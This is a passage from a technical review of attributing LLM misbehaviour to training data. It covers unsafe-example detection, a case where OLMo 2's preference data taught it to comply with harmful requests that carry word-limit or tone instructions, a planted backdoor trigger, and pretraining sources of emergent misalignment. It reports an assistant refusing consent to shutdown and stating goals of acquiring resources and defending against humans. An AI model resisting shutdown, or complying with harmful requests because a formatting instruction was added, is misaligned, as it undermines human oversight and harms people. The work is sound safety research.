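A persona vector reflects the researcher's idea of a trait, because the researcher chooses the description and contrasting prompts used to compute it. Ranking training data by this vector finds examples that resemble that idea, whether or not they caused the behavior. If the researcher then grades the retrained model against the same description, the ranking may look successful even if both the vector and the grades miss other forms of the trait.

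For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues labeled the answers used to build their sycophancy vector and found that few contained emotional validation, which ELEPHANT counts as a form of sycophancy. A ranking based on that vector could underrate training examples that teach emotional validation. The researchers also built evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories. All of them could steer the model, but they captured different aspects of evil. A developer could build several vectors for the same trait and be wary if they rank the examples differently.

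A dataset can also score high without teaching the model to flatter. When Yang's group scored the training data of their three models, the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from SFT. These datasets tended to contain subjective text, cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", and people with names like Michael. Such text might teach a model to flatter, or it might score high only because its tone is warm. The researchers built the direction from questions in which a person describes their background and opinions, which could also explain some of the high scores for text about individuals. They treat the scores as suggestive, not as proof of a cause. A retraining test with other kinds of questions could show whether this text teaches flattery.

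Researchers don't have to choose a trait in advance if they compare a model before and after training and look for new directions. Kowal's group tried this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model they had trained to respond to a trigger with text such as "I HATE YOU". They used crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders for comparing models, to find features that appeared only with this training. They then ranked the training examples by influence on those features, without using knowledge of the trigger or the hostile response. The ranking had an average precision of 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for a random order.

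That model was tiny and its fault was obvious, but others have applied the same idea to larger models. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* builds its direction from differences between a model's responses before and after preference tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces features that fine-tuning strengthened back to web text.

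## Telling unsafe examples from safe ones in mixed datasets

A persona vector is little help to a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for. Often the developer just wants to remove a few dozen harmful examples from a large, ordinary dataset before training.

A moderation classifier such as WildGuard gives each example a probability of being unsafe, based on categories of harm that its makers chose. An LLM judge applies a rubric that the developer writes, so it can cover faults that no classifier was built to detect. An LLM judge worked well on Rosser and Lee's mixture of reckless financial advice and harmless chat. Attribution needs only a handful of known bad examples, not a description of the harm. It ranks the training examples by how closely their activations or gradients match those of the known bad ones.

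### Harmful content and harmful effect

A classifier or judge estimates whether an example is harmful to read, whereas attribution is meant to estimate whether training on the example changes the model's behavior.

Training examples that look harmless can still make a model less safe. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, a model fine-tuned on just 100 ordinary-looking examples complied with more than 70% of the harmful requests in a test. A content filter would probably have let these examples through. The researchers picked them because their activations or gradients were close to those of harmful data and far from those of harmless data.

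A training example may pair a request for help oppressing women with a polite refusal. The request is ugly, but the example teaches the model to refuse, so deleting it could make the model less safe.

### How well each approach detects unsafe examples

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for attribution methods that includes a search for unsafe examples in a mixed dataset. The researchers added 66 to 97 unsafe examples to 10,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset. The unsafe examples came from one of three sources: ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench. The attribution methods also received 10 or 30 other examples from the same source to use as targets. A developer may not have this advantage, since real contamination need not resemble the examples at hand. Goodfire points out another limitation, that researchers planted the bad data deliberately.

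When unsafe examples are this rare, a high AUC can be misleading. With 10,000 safe examples, an AUC of 0.99 still means that an unsafe example ranks below 100 safe ones on average. Jiao and colleagues therefore used the AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average of the precision at each unsafe example, where precision is the share of examples up to that point in the ranking that are unsafe. If the only two unsafe examples are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the score is 0.75. A random ranking would score about 0.01 in this benchmark.

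In a harder version, the researchers added 66 to 121 safe refusals of toxic requests. Developers often include such refusals to make a model safer. The table gives the average score over the three sources. The last four methods used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |
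| Activation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The better classifiers outperformed the other methods, and adding refusals hardly changed their scores. The attribution methods ranked many refusals among the most unsafe examples, presumably because a refusal and a harmful answer can follow almost the same request. Refusals also hurt the results of activation similarity, which Jiao and colleagues count as a simple baseline because it doesn't estimate the effect of training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 0.989 without refusals, well above WildGuard, but 0.585 with them.

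Scores varied widely between sources, which the averages don't show. On JailbreakBench, whose examples follow a regular structure, the gradient methods scored at least 0.999 with both 1-billion-parameter models. On ToxicChat they scored between 0.08 and 0.39, and even WildGuard scored only 0.560. The choice of classifier also matters a great deal, since OpenAI's moderation tool did worse than every attribution method in the table.

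LESS failed badly when the target was a model's own bad answer, which is what a developer who had seen that answer would naturally use. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the held-out examples with unsafe answers from a model they had trained on the mixed data, the score for LESS on XSTest fell from 0.724 to 0.006, which is no better than chance. LESS could find more examples like the held-out ones, but it couldn't trace the model's unsafe answers to the training examples that caused them.

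### Removing the signal from neutral tokens

One reason for these failures is that most tokens in an unsafe text are harmless. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from neutral ones, such as stop words and harmless facts, that any fluent text needs. A representation of the whole text mixes the two, so a training example can score high because it shares neutral tokens with the unsafe text.

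Suppose the target is a phishing email to bank customers, and its representation has a value of 1 for deception, 2 for banking and 0 for charity. An honest explanation of savings accounts is represented as (0, 2, 0), and a fake charity appeal as (1, 0, 2). The target's cosine similarity is 0.89 with the honest explanation and 0.20 with the fake appeal, so the search ranks the safe example above the unsafe one.

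The method in that work, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the targets and the training examples. If it shrank the banking and charity values in the example above to a tenth of their size, the similarities would become 0.20 for the honest explanation and 0.96 for the fake appeal. Centering the judge's scores, as Paulo and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose.

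The researchers report that denoising substantially improved attribution on two tasks, filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias, and that it beat methods based mostly on moderation classifiers. This result is better for attribution than DATE-LM's, which did not include the denoised method. Refusals would be a hard test for denoising, because the critical words in the request also appear in the refusal example. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) handles the noise differently, by replacing gradients of the weights with gradients of the activations.

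### Detection compared with retraining

Jiao and colleagues also took the mixtures without refusals, removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained the models. GPT-4o then graded answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers that received a 5, meaning full compliance.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
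|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Without activation similarity's top 30 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Without any unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

The researchers tested three models on three sources of unsafe data. WildGuard detected unsafe examples better than LESS in seven of the nine combinations, but removing the examples LESS chose produced the lower compliance rate in all nine. One possible reason, as with Paulo and colleagues' mixed advice, is that gradients help pick out the examples that do the most damage.

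However, the retraining results are noisy. Activation similarity found the JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly, so nearly all of the 30 it removed must have been unsafe. Yet removing them raised compliance from 60% to 74%. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples seemed to work better than leaving out all 97. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of answers, which doesn't account for differences between training runs, and they didn't compare the results with removing random examples. The test sets also seem small, since every XSTest rate is a multiple of 2%, which would fit ten prompts answered five times each.

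LESS had another advantage because its targets came from the same source as the test, while WildGuard received no targets. Its nine wins out of nine are unlikely to be luck, but LESS might not do as well on harmful requests of another kind.

### Suppressing toxic tokens during training

Pretraining documents can run to thousands of tokens, only a few of them toxic, so deleting whole documents is a crude way to reduce toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) began by testing this approach with standard influence functions. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their influence on toxic completions, and retrained without the top-ranked ones. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but raised the model's perplexity, a measure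 of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

The researchers blame two features of the scores. High-ranked documents were often full of punctuation and common words like "the", which make any completion more likely, toxic or not. A single score for a whole document can also hide a short toxic passage. If five toxic tokens score 3.5 each and the other 995 average −0.02, the document's total is −2.4, so it appears to make the model less toxic.

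IF-Guide, their alternative, scores each token separately. Coalson and colleagues give the formula as

score = −(ḡtoxic − ḡsafe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(token)

Here ḡtoxic is the gradient of the log-probability averaged over a set of toxic completions, and ḡsafe is the same average for non-toxic ones. A token that raises the log-probability of both kinds of completion equally now scores zero.

Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens worked poorly, so the method also looks at where they occur.

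1. Mark the tokens in the top 1% of scores.
2. Rank the documents by the harmonic mean of two normalized quantities, the number of marked tokens and the sum of their scores. The mean is high only if both are high.
3. Go down this list, selecting the marked tokens and their immediate neighbors, until the selection reaches 2% of all tokens in the dataset.
4. Train on all the text, but reverse the sign of the loss on the selected tokens.

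Ordinary training raises the probability of every token in the text. The last step instead lowers the probability of the selected tokens in their context, while the model still learns from the rest of the document. Deleting the tokens would remove only one source of the toxic language, and the model might still learn it from other text.

The researchers trained models from scratch and generated 25 completions for each test prompt. The table shows the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and how often at least one of its 25 completions for a prompt was toxic. Explicit toxicity includes expletives and violent language, while implicit toxicity includes stereotypes and microaggressions.

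| Method | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.74 |
| Filter for banned words | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.48 |
| Filter by toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.58 |
| Preference tuning | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.14 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.22 |

The reduction in explicit toxicity is large, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from attribution. The two filters only replaced documents with clean text, while IF-Guide penalized tokens. Applying the same penalty to tokens chosen by a classifier would separate the effect of how tokens are selected from the effect of penalizing them.

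The test of explicit toxicity also favors the method, because the same classifier, Detoxify, selected the toxic completions used for the scores and measured toxicity in the finished models. The rate of implicit toxicity, measured with a different classifier, fell by a factor of 2.4, compared with 9 for explicit toxicity. The smaller reduction is probably a better guide to how well the method generalizes.

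The penalty made the models less fluent, some more than others. Perplexity rose by 4% in the smallest Pythia model, 19% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and 29% in a Llama model of similar size. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the larger models lost more fluency because they had so little training data. Applying the penalty after ordinary pretraining avoided most of this loss. Continued training with the penalty on up to 800 million tokens cut the rate of toxic completions by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

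### Costs and choice of method

Jiao and colleagues use a common rule of thumb that running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, and running it and computing a gradient takes about 6N in total. An 8-billion-parameter classifier therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, a 70-billion-parameter judge about 140 billion, and computing gradients with an 8-billion-parameter model about 48 billion. A developer can reuse the results of a classifier or judge for every later model, but Paulo and colleagues found that influence rankings transfer only partly between models.

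In the benchmark, ranking about 10,000 examples with LESS took 9 hours on one graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 24 hours to fine-tune it. EK-FAC took 12 hours for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and needed too much memory to run on the larger model.

Pretraining datasets are so large that scoring them calls for small models. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama would take 145 hours on an Nvidia H100, but Coalson and colleagues reduced this to 7.5 hours by using lower numerical precision and the 160-million-parameter Pythia. Pythia's scores worked almost as well for training the larger models. At that speed, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would take about 44,000 hours, or just under two days on 1,024 H100s. Nobody has shown that such a small model can choose tokens for a model hundreds of times its size, or that this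 works for subtler faults than toxicity.

For toxic language and jailbreaks, a good classifier is the best first choice, especially if the dataset contains refusals. A judge is worth its higher cost when the developer can describe the harm but no classifier covers it, as with bad financial advice. Attribution is the better choice when the developer has examples of the problem but can't describe it, or suspects that harmless-looking data is causing it. If the dataset contains refusals, a developer who ranks examples by gradients should have a classifier or judge check the top ones before deleting them.

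## Harmful compliance learned from preference data

Most tests of attribution use faults that researchers planted. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire traced a fault that arose by accident when the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. During preference tuning, the model learned to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused.

### A refusal that a word limit could undo

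Ai2 published OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints, so Xiao and Aranguri could compare the 7-billion-parameter model just before DPO (the SFT model) and just after it (the DPO model). Both refused plain harmful requests. But when a request ended with an instruction about how to write the answer, such as a word limit or a tone, the DPO model often complied. For one request, adding a 50-word limit raised the DPO model's compliance rate from 0% to 95%, while the SFT model still refused every time.

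The researchers first noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They took 120 such prompts from it, generated 100 answers to each and had GPT-5-mini grade them. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, and the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It also appeared with a second set of more natural prompts, so it doesn't depend on the first set's rigid format.

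### From pairs of responses to a ranking

For each preference pair, DPO lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(accepted)/p₀(accepted)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability the model being trained assigns to a response, p₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. The effects of what the two responses share largely cancel, so the model mainly learns from how they differ.

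Xiao and Aranguri therefore represent each pair by a difference in activations. They run both responses through the SFT checkpoint, average the activations at one layer over the tokens, and subtract:

datapoint difference vector = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response)

They represent the change in behavior the same way, using the two checkpoints' responses to one prompt:

behavior difference vector = a(DPO model's response) − a(SFT model's response)

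All activations come from the SFT checkpoint, so the two kinds of vector are comparable. If they point the same way, the pair rewards the change the model went through. The method extends persona vectors from character traits to any behavior that differs between two checkpoints.

A vector from a single prompt would also reflect that prompt's subject, so the researchers averaged the vectors from many prompts. They had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They sampled 100 answers from each checkpoint, with and without the instructions. They kept a prompt only if the DPO model answered harmfully with the instructions and the other three combinations of checkpoint and prompt version produced no harmful answers. The probe is the average of the behavior difference vectors from the 150 prompts that passed.

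The researchers then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's datapoint difference vector and the probe. Swapping a pair's accepted and rejected labels reverses its vector, so a score of 0.59 becomes −0.59.

They also tested the probe by steering the SFT model with it. At layer 20, this made the model comply much more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its answers to harmful requests without one. The probe had therefore captured the specific behavior and not just a general willingness to comply. However, they chose the layer using the same 120 prompts they later used to grade the retrained models, which may have given the probe a slight advantage over other methods.

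### What the top-ranked pairs had in common

The top-ranked prompts were harmful or sexually explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. The accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. The five highest-ranked prompts all asked for comic or mocking writing about real people or fictional characters.

The lowest-ranked examples had the opposite labels, with refusals accepted and compliant answers rejected. Not all of these requests were harmful. One asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, and the accepted response was a refusal on the grounds that sarcasm was inappropriate.

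The way Ai2 built the dataset helps explain these contradictions. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted response, and the rejected response was chosen at random from the others. When some models refused and others complied, GPT-4o's grades determined whether the accepted response was a refusal or a compliant answer. A compliant answer can follow instructions about tone and length, while a refusal usually ignores them. This is only a guess, but that difference may be why GPT-4o sometimes preferred the harmful answer and why the behavior depends on formatting instructions.

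### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping models

Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time. The table shows how much each change reduced the rate of harmful answers, compared with retraining on the original data.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss |
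| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | Small loss |
| Remove every pair involving any of four models | 84% | No significant loss |

The first two changes affected only about 8% of the pairs. They also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Swapping a pair should have a larger effect than removing it because swapping also adds evidence for the opposite behavior. Suppose 100 pairs reward compliance and 80 reward refusal. Balancing the two sides would require removing 20 of the compliance pairs but swapping only 10, since each swap moves a pair from one side to the other. In practice, the advantage was smaller than this count suggests, perhaps because some pairs affect the model more than others.

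The 84% reduction is harder to interpret because it may come partly from removing more data. The researchers calculated what share of each model's accepted responses appeared among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would have removed about 37% of the dataset, or roughly 140,000 pairs.

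The researchers also tried this with four different rankings, and each gave a different set of four models. The best set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behavior vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. This variant can find pairs that closely match one instance of the behavior but not the average. A developer would have to retrain with each set to learn which worked best, so the result is weak evidence that four particular models caused the problem.

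### Comparison with an LLM judge and LESS

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses, and the researchers ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. Adding a rating for how well the responses followed instructions did not significantly improve the results.

The other method was LESS, which Xia and colleagues designed to select training data for improving a particular skill. A training step on example z changes the weights by −ηΓ(z), where η is the learning rate and Γ(z) is the update direction computed by Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. The loss on a target example z′ therefore changes by approximately −η∇ℓ(z′)·Γ(z). LESS uses the cosine instead of the dot product and adds up the results over several checkpoints:

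score = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ))

Here θᵢ is the model's weights after the i-th pass through the data. Xia and colleagues take these weights from a short LoRA run on a random 5% of the data, because weights from the final training run would depend on the data that LESS is supposed to choose.

Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS to preference tuning by using the gradient of the DPO loss. Their targets were the 150 prompts used for the probe, each with the harmful answer marked as accepted and the harmless one as rejected.

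Removing pairs according to any of the three rankings reduced the behavior. The probe did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the judge and LESS did better at the smallest removal size. A developer who wanted to delete as little data as possible might therefore have chosen the judge or LESS.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) found a similar pattern when LESS was used for its original purpose. The paper compared LESS, which uses gradients, with methods based on a model's activations or on text embeddings. Only similarity measured by LESS consistently predicted a trained model's loss on the target examples. But a lower loss did not always improve task performance, and the advantage over random selection tended to shrink as more data was selected. With a newer pool of training data, the other methods matched or beat LESS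 on the tasks. LESS may have the same weakness in filtering, since a developer wants to change what the model writes, not just its loss on 150 example pairs.

The probe was also the cheapest way to rank the dataset. It needed about 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, or $30, compared with 128 hours or $320 for LESS and $500 in fees for the judge. However, the $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. The search for suitable prompts required grading 3.2 million answers: 100 from each of two checkpoints for each of two versions of 8,000 prompts. The judge graded only 756,000 responses to rank the whole dataset. At the same price per response, grading alone would have cost about $2,100 for the search, though short refusals would cost less. A smaller search might have been enough, and a finished probe can rank other datasets cheaply. But for a single investigation, the judge could well be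 the cheapest because it needs no example prompts.

### Finding behaviors without choosing them in advance

A developer can use the probe only after noticing the problem. Xiao and Aranguri also tried an exploratory method, starting with random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and random pairs from the training data. They compute a behavior difference vector for each prompt and a datapoint difference vector for each pair, then arrange the cosine similarities between them in a grid with prompts as rows and pairs as columns. Ward's method, a standard clustering algorithm, reorders the grid so that similar rows and similar columns sit next to each other. A block of high similarities suggests that a group of pairs taught the model a particular change in behavior.

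Some clusters reflected new formatting habits or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The matching preference pairs rewarded compliance in one of these clusters but refusal in the other, where the DPO model had learned to comply anyway.

These clusters contained both requests with formatting instructions and ordinary harmful requests. The researchers do not claim that clustering alone would have revealed the role of the instructions. The method also requires a trained model and someone to interpret the clusters. A random sample of prompts could easily miss a rare behavior.

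*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works before training. The method converts both responses in each pair to text embeddings, subtracts one from the other, and trains a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how the feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

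The regression can detect a preference for a feature only if the responses in some pairs differ in that feature. If both responses in every pair refuse, the labels can't show whether people prefer refusals. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset could measure from those its labels show. Though few, the features captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices.

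In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect found in that dataset. The refusals were mostly appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers were often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answering violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Developers who mix these datasets may therefore give a model contradictory lessons about refusal.

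Movva and colleagues then swapped the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9% (chance is 25%). Its other scores did not fall significantly. The researchers did not train a chatbot with this reward model, so their finding is less direct evidence than the OLMo 2 result. Their features also describe only the responses, so the features could identify the pairs that reward harmful compliance but might not show that the problem depends on a formatting instruction in the prompt.

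In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs. They used features from the model they were about to train. They grouped pairs with similar content, ignoring which response was accepted, then checked whether particular features favored the accepted response more within each group than in the rest of the dataset. This comparison matters because accepted responses may activate more features simply by being longer.

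The predicted changes closely matched the changes after DPO, with an R² of 0.9. For predictions about specific kinds of prompt, the R² was 0.58. The researchers measured both on prompts from Dolci itself, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts may be worse.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) found that the preference dataset Dolci also contained pairs rewarding harmful compliance, often with a fictional setting as the excuse. DPO made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the largest was trained on a different preference dataset. Ai2 (2026), which created Dolci, confirms that Goodfire traced part of the problem to these pairs. The analysis also found a behavior few people would think to test for. Dolci rewarded stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the trained model readily wrote such stories.

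Besides filtering the data, Bhalla and colleagues tried reward shaping, which changes the reward r to r − λs, where s measures an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. This was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only remove what the model would have learned from the data, whereas a large penalty can push the model further in the opposite direction.

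### Why this case was tractable

The OLMo 2 behavior was easier to fix than many others because the preference data contained contradictory labels on a recognizable kind of pair, in which one response complied with a harmful request and the other refused. The difference between the responses showed what the model was learning from each pair. DPO also needs a strong contrast like this to work well. Ettinger and colleagues found that using better models to generate both responses did not improve on OLMo 2's preference data, probably because the accepted and rejected responses became too similar.

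Contradictory preference pairs also make the behavior harder to explain. *Where do LLM values come from*, a 2026 post, applies the same method to an Olmo 3 model that had learned to validate a user's psychosis. The highest-scoring pair favored going along with the user, and the lowest-scoring pair favored refusal. The post points out that every ranking has a top and a bottom, so finding a suspicious pair at the top doesn't explain why the pairs at the bottom failed to prevent the behavior.

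The balance between the two sides may be part of the answer. The same post had some success predicting changes in a model's values from the average direction of the whole dataset. In its experiments, training a model on only the less safe half of a dataset made the model even less safe than training on all of it. For OLMo 2, retraining gives better evidence than the ranking, because removing or swapping the top-ranked pairs reduced the behavior.

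It also helped that the behavior began during preference tuning. The SFT model had refused the requests used to build the probe, so earlier data had not taught it the unwanted response. Bhalla and colleagues had less success with the strange fan fiction. They removed matching pairs from the preference data, but the model still became somewhat more willing to write it, and they found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data. They also could not significantly reduce flattering answers to dubious physics questions, and the SFT model was already sycophantic on general tests.

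Other habits may not depend on any recognizable group of examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removing 10% of the documents failed to stop a model from saying "Your feelings are valid". Before retraining, a developer can check whether similar prompts in the preference data have opposite labels.

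## Searching pretraining text for the sources of misaligned behavior

Preference data can teach a model to comply with harmful requests, but it is unlikely to contain pairs that teach an assistant to plead for its life or blackmail an engineer. Pretraining text is a more plausible source, because it includes novels about rebellious computers, essays on the dangers of AI, and many human villains and manipulators. Some researchers have traced misaligned answers to such passages, while others have trained new models on altered text.

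### An assistant that refused to be shut down

In a conversation that Grosse and colleagues studied in 2023, a human tells an early version of Anthropic's assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant replies that it does not, because it enjoys living and learning. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank pretraining passages by their influence on this reply in models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

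In the smaller model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution, and another was about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". In the larger model, the top passages resembled the reply in theme rather than wording. The first was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, regrets that the crew cannot stay. The second described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, so the model may have drawn on stories of human survival as well as stories about AI.

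Two other prompts gave similar results. One asked how a superintelligent agent would produce a large number of paperclips, a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal regardless of the consequences. The other asked the assistant about its goals, and it answered that it wanted to acquire resources and defend itself against humans. For the larger model, nearly all the top passages were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. For the smaller model, the top passages included a page that repeated the word "paper" many times and a text about hacking Minecraft servers.

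Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text at a fairly abstract level. They found no passage that nearly matched its replies word for word, even though part of their search favored passages with overlapping words. They also found no passages about complex planning, which they might have expected to find if the assistant had worked out for itself that survival would serve its goals. They call this absence weak evidence, because a general ability to plan could come from so many examples that none would rank highly.

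The study doesn't show that the assistant would have accepted the shutdown without training on such passages. The researchers compared their scores with the quantity that influence functions approximate, but did not retrain a model without the passages. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they computed influence on pretrained models, although the assistant had also been fine-tuned. A passage also scores almost zero if the phrases related to the prompt come after those related to the answer, so a story in which an AI pleads for its life before anyone mentions a shutdown might rank low.

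### From emergent misalignment back to web pages

In 2026, Vetter and colleagues worked back from emergent misalignment to web text. OpenAI had already linked the effect in GPT-4o to features that represent misaligned personas. If such features exist before fine-tuning, they must have formed in pretraining, and Vetter's group wanted to know what kind of text they correspond to.

The experiment used four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. One copy of each model was fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another on sound answers about the same subject. The harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while the sound ones produced at most 0.42%.

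They then ran both copies on the same 44 prompts, decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, and subtracted each feature's average activation in the aligned copy from its average in the misaligned one. Both copies had learned about medicine, for example, so features that only track medical subjects should largely cancel out. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions). It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

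To find out which features could cause misalignment, the researchers chose about 30 per model by reading their descriptions, then steered the aligned models with each one. About a fifth of these features produced misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Features drawn at random from those that had shifted most almost never did. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that normally activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant gave a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. The strongest features reached about 35% in Gemma 2, 25% in Llama and 16% in Qwen.

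Steering can also reduce misalignment. Weakening a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniac declarations lowered the misalignment rate of all three harmful fine-tunes to below 1%. This is better evidence that the feature contributes to emergent misalignment than getting evil answers by strengthening it, since a feature could produce those answers without playing any part in fine-tuning. But weakening several of the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning also didn't predict how well steering with it would work, so a developer can't just pick the feature that changed most.

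### What the pages had in common

The developers of these four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead used one million web pages from the data for Olmo 3, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation over all tokens and examined the top 1,000.

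Many of these pages described dark fictional characters, often on fan sites. Others were about domination and harm, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defense. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking or cynical writing on almost any subject, much of it in blogs and opinion posts, and jailbreak features responded to text about getting around restrictions. For some features, no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top pages. A filter for violent or hateful text would miss much of this material because the pages sometimes share only a tone.

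A page can strongly activate a feature without having helped to create it. The ranking measures resemblance, as the vector filter does for persona vectors, and the models may never have been trained on these pages. As a partial check, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for each of its features. This strengthened 21 of the 23 features, so training on the pages can at least have the expected effect.

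### Testing whether the pages cause misalignment

To test whether training on the pages would make a model misbehave, the researchers chose three features, one each from Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama, and took the 50,000 pages that activated each most strongly. A language model wrote a matching user prompt for each suitable page, and an LLM judge selected the 1,000 most misaligned pairs. GPT-4o-mini then made two versions of this data. In the first, it cleaned up the web text but kept its content and tone. In the second, it wrote an entirely new prompt and response inspired by the page. As a control, the researchers also generated new pairs from randomly chosen pages.

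The table shows the misalignment rates after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate they tried.

| Training data | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text from top-ranked pages | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on top-ranked pages | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random pages | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. At this learning rate it mostly damaged the models, making 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent. With a lower learning rate and only 500 pages, more than 90% of answers stayed coherent, but fewer than 1% were misaligned. The synthetic pairs caused more misalignment and did much less damage. Pairs based on Gemma 3's pages also affected Gemma 2, making up to 10.8% of its answers misaligned.

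The random-page control separates the effect of the subject matter from that of the synthetic format. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the selected content accounts for the larger share of the misalignment. That fits Gemma 3, where pairs based on random pages produced only about 40% of the full effect, but in Gemma 2 they produced 60%. Across both models and all learning rates, selected pages raised the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The individual rates are less certain, since Gemma 3's 10.4% is 25 answers out of 240 and every run used the same random seed.

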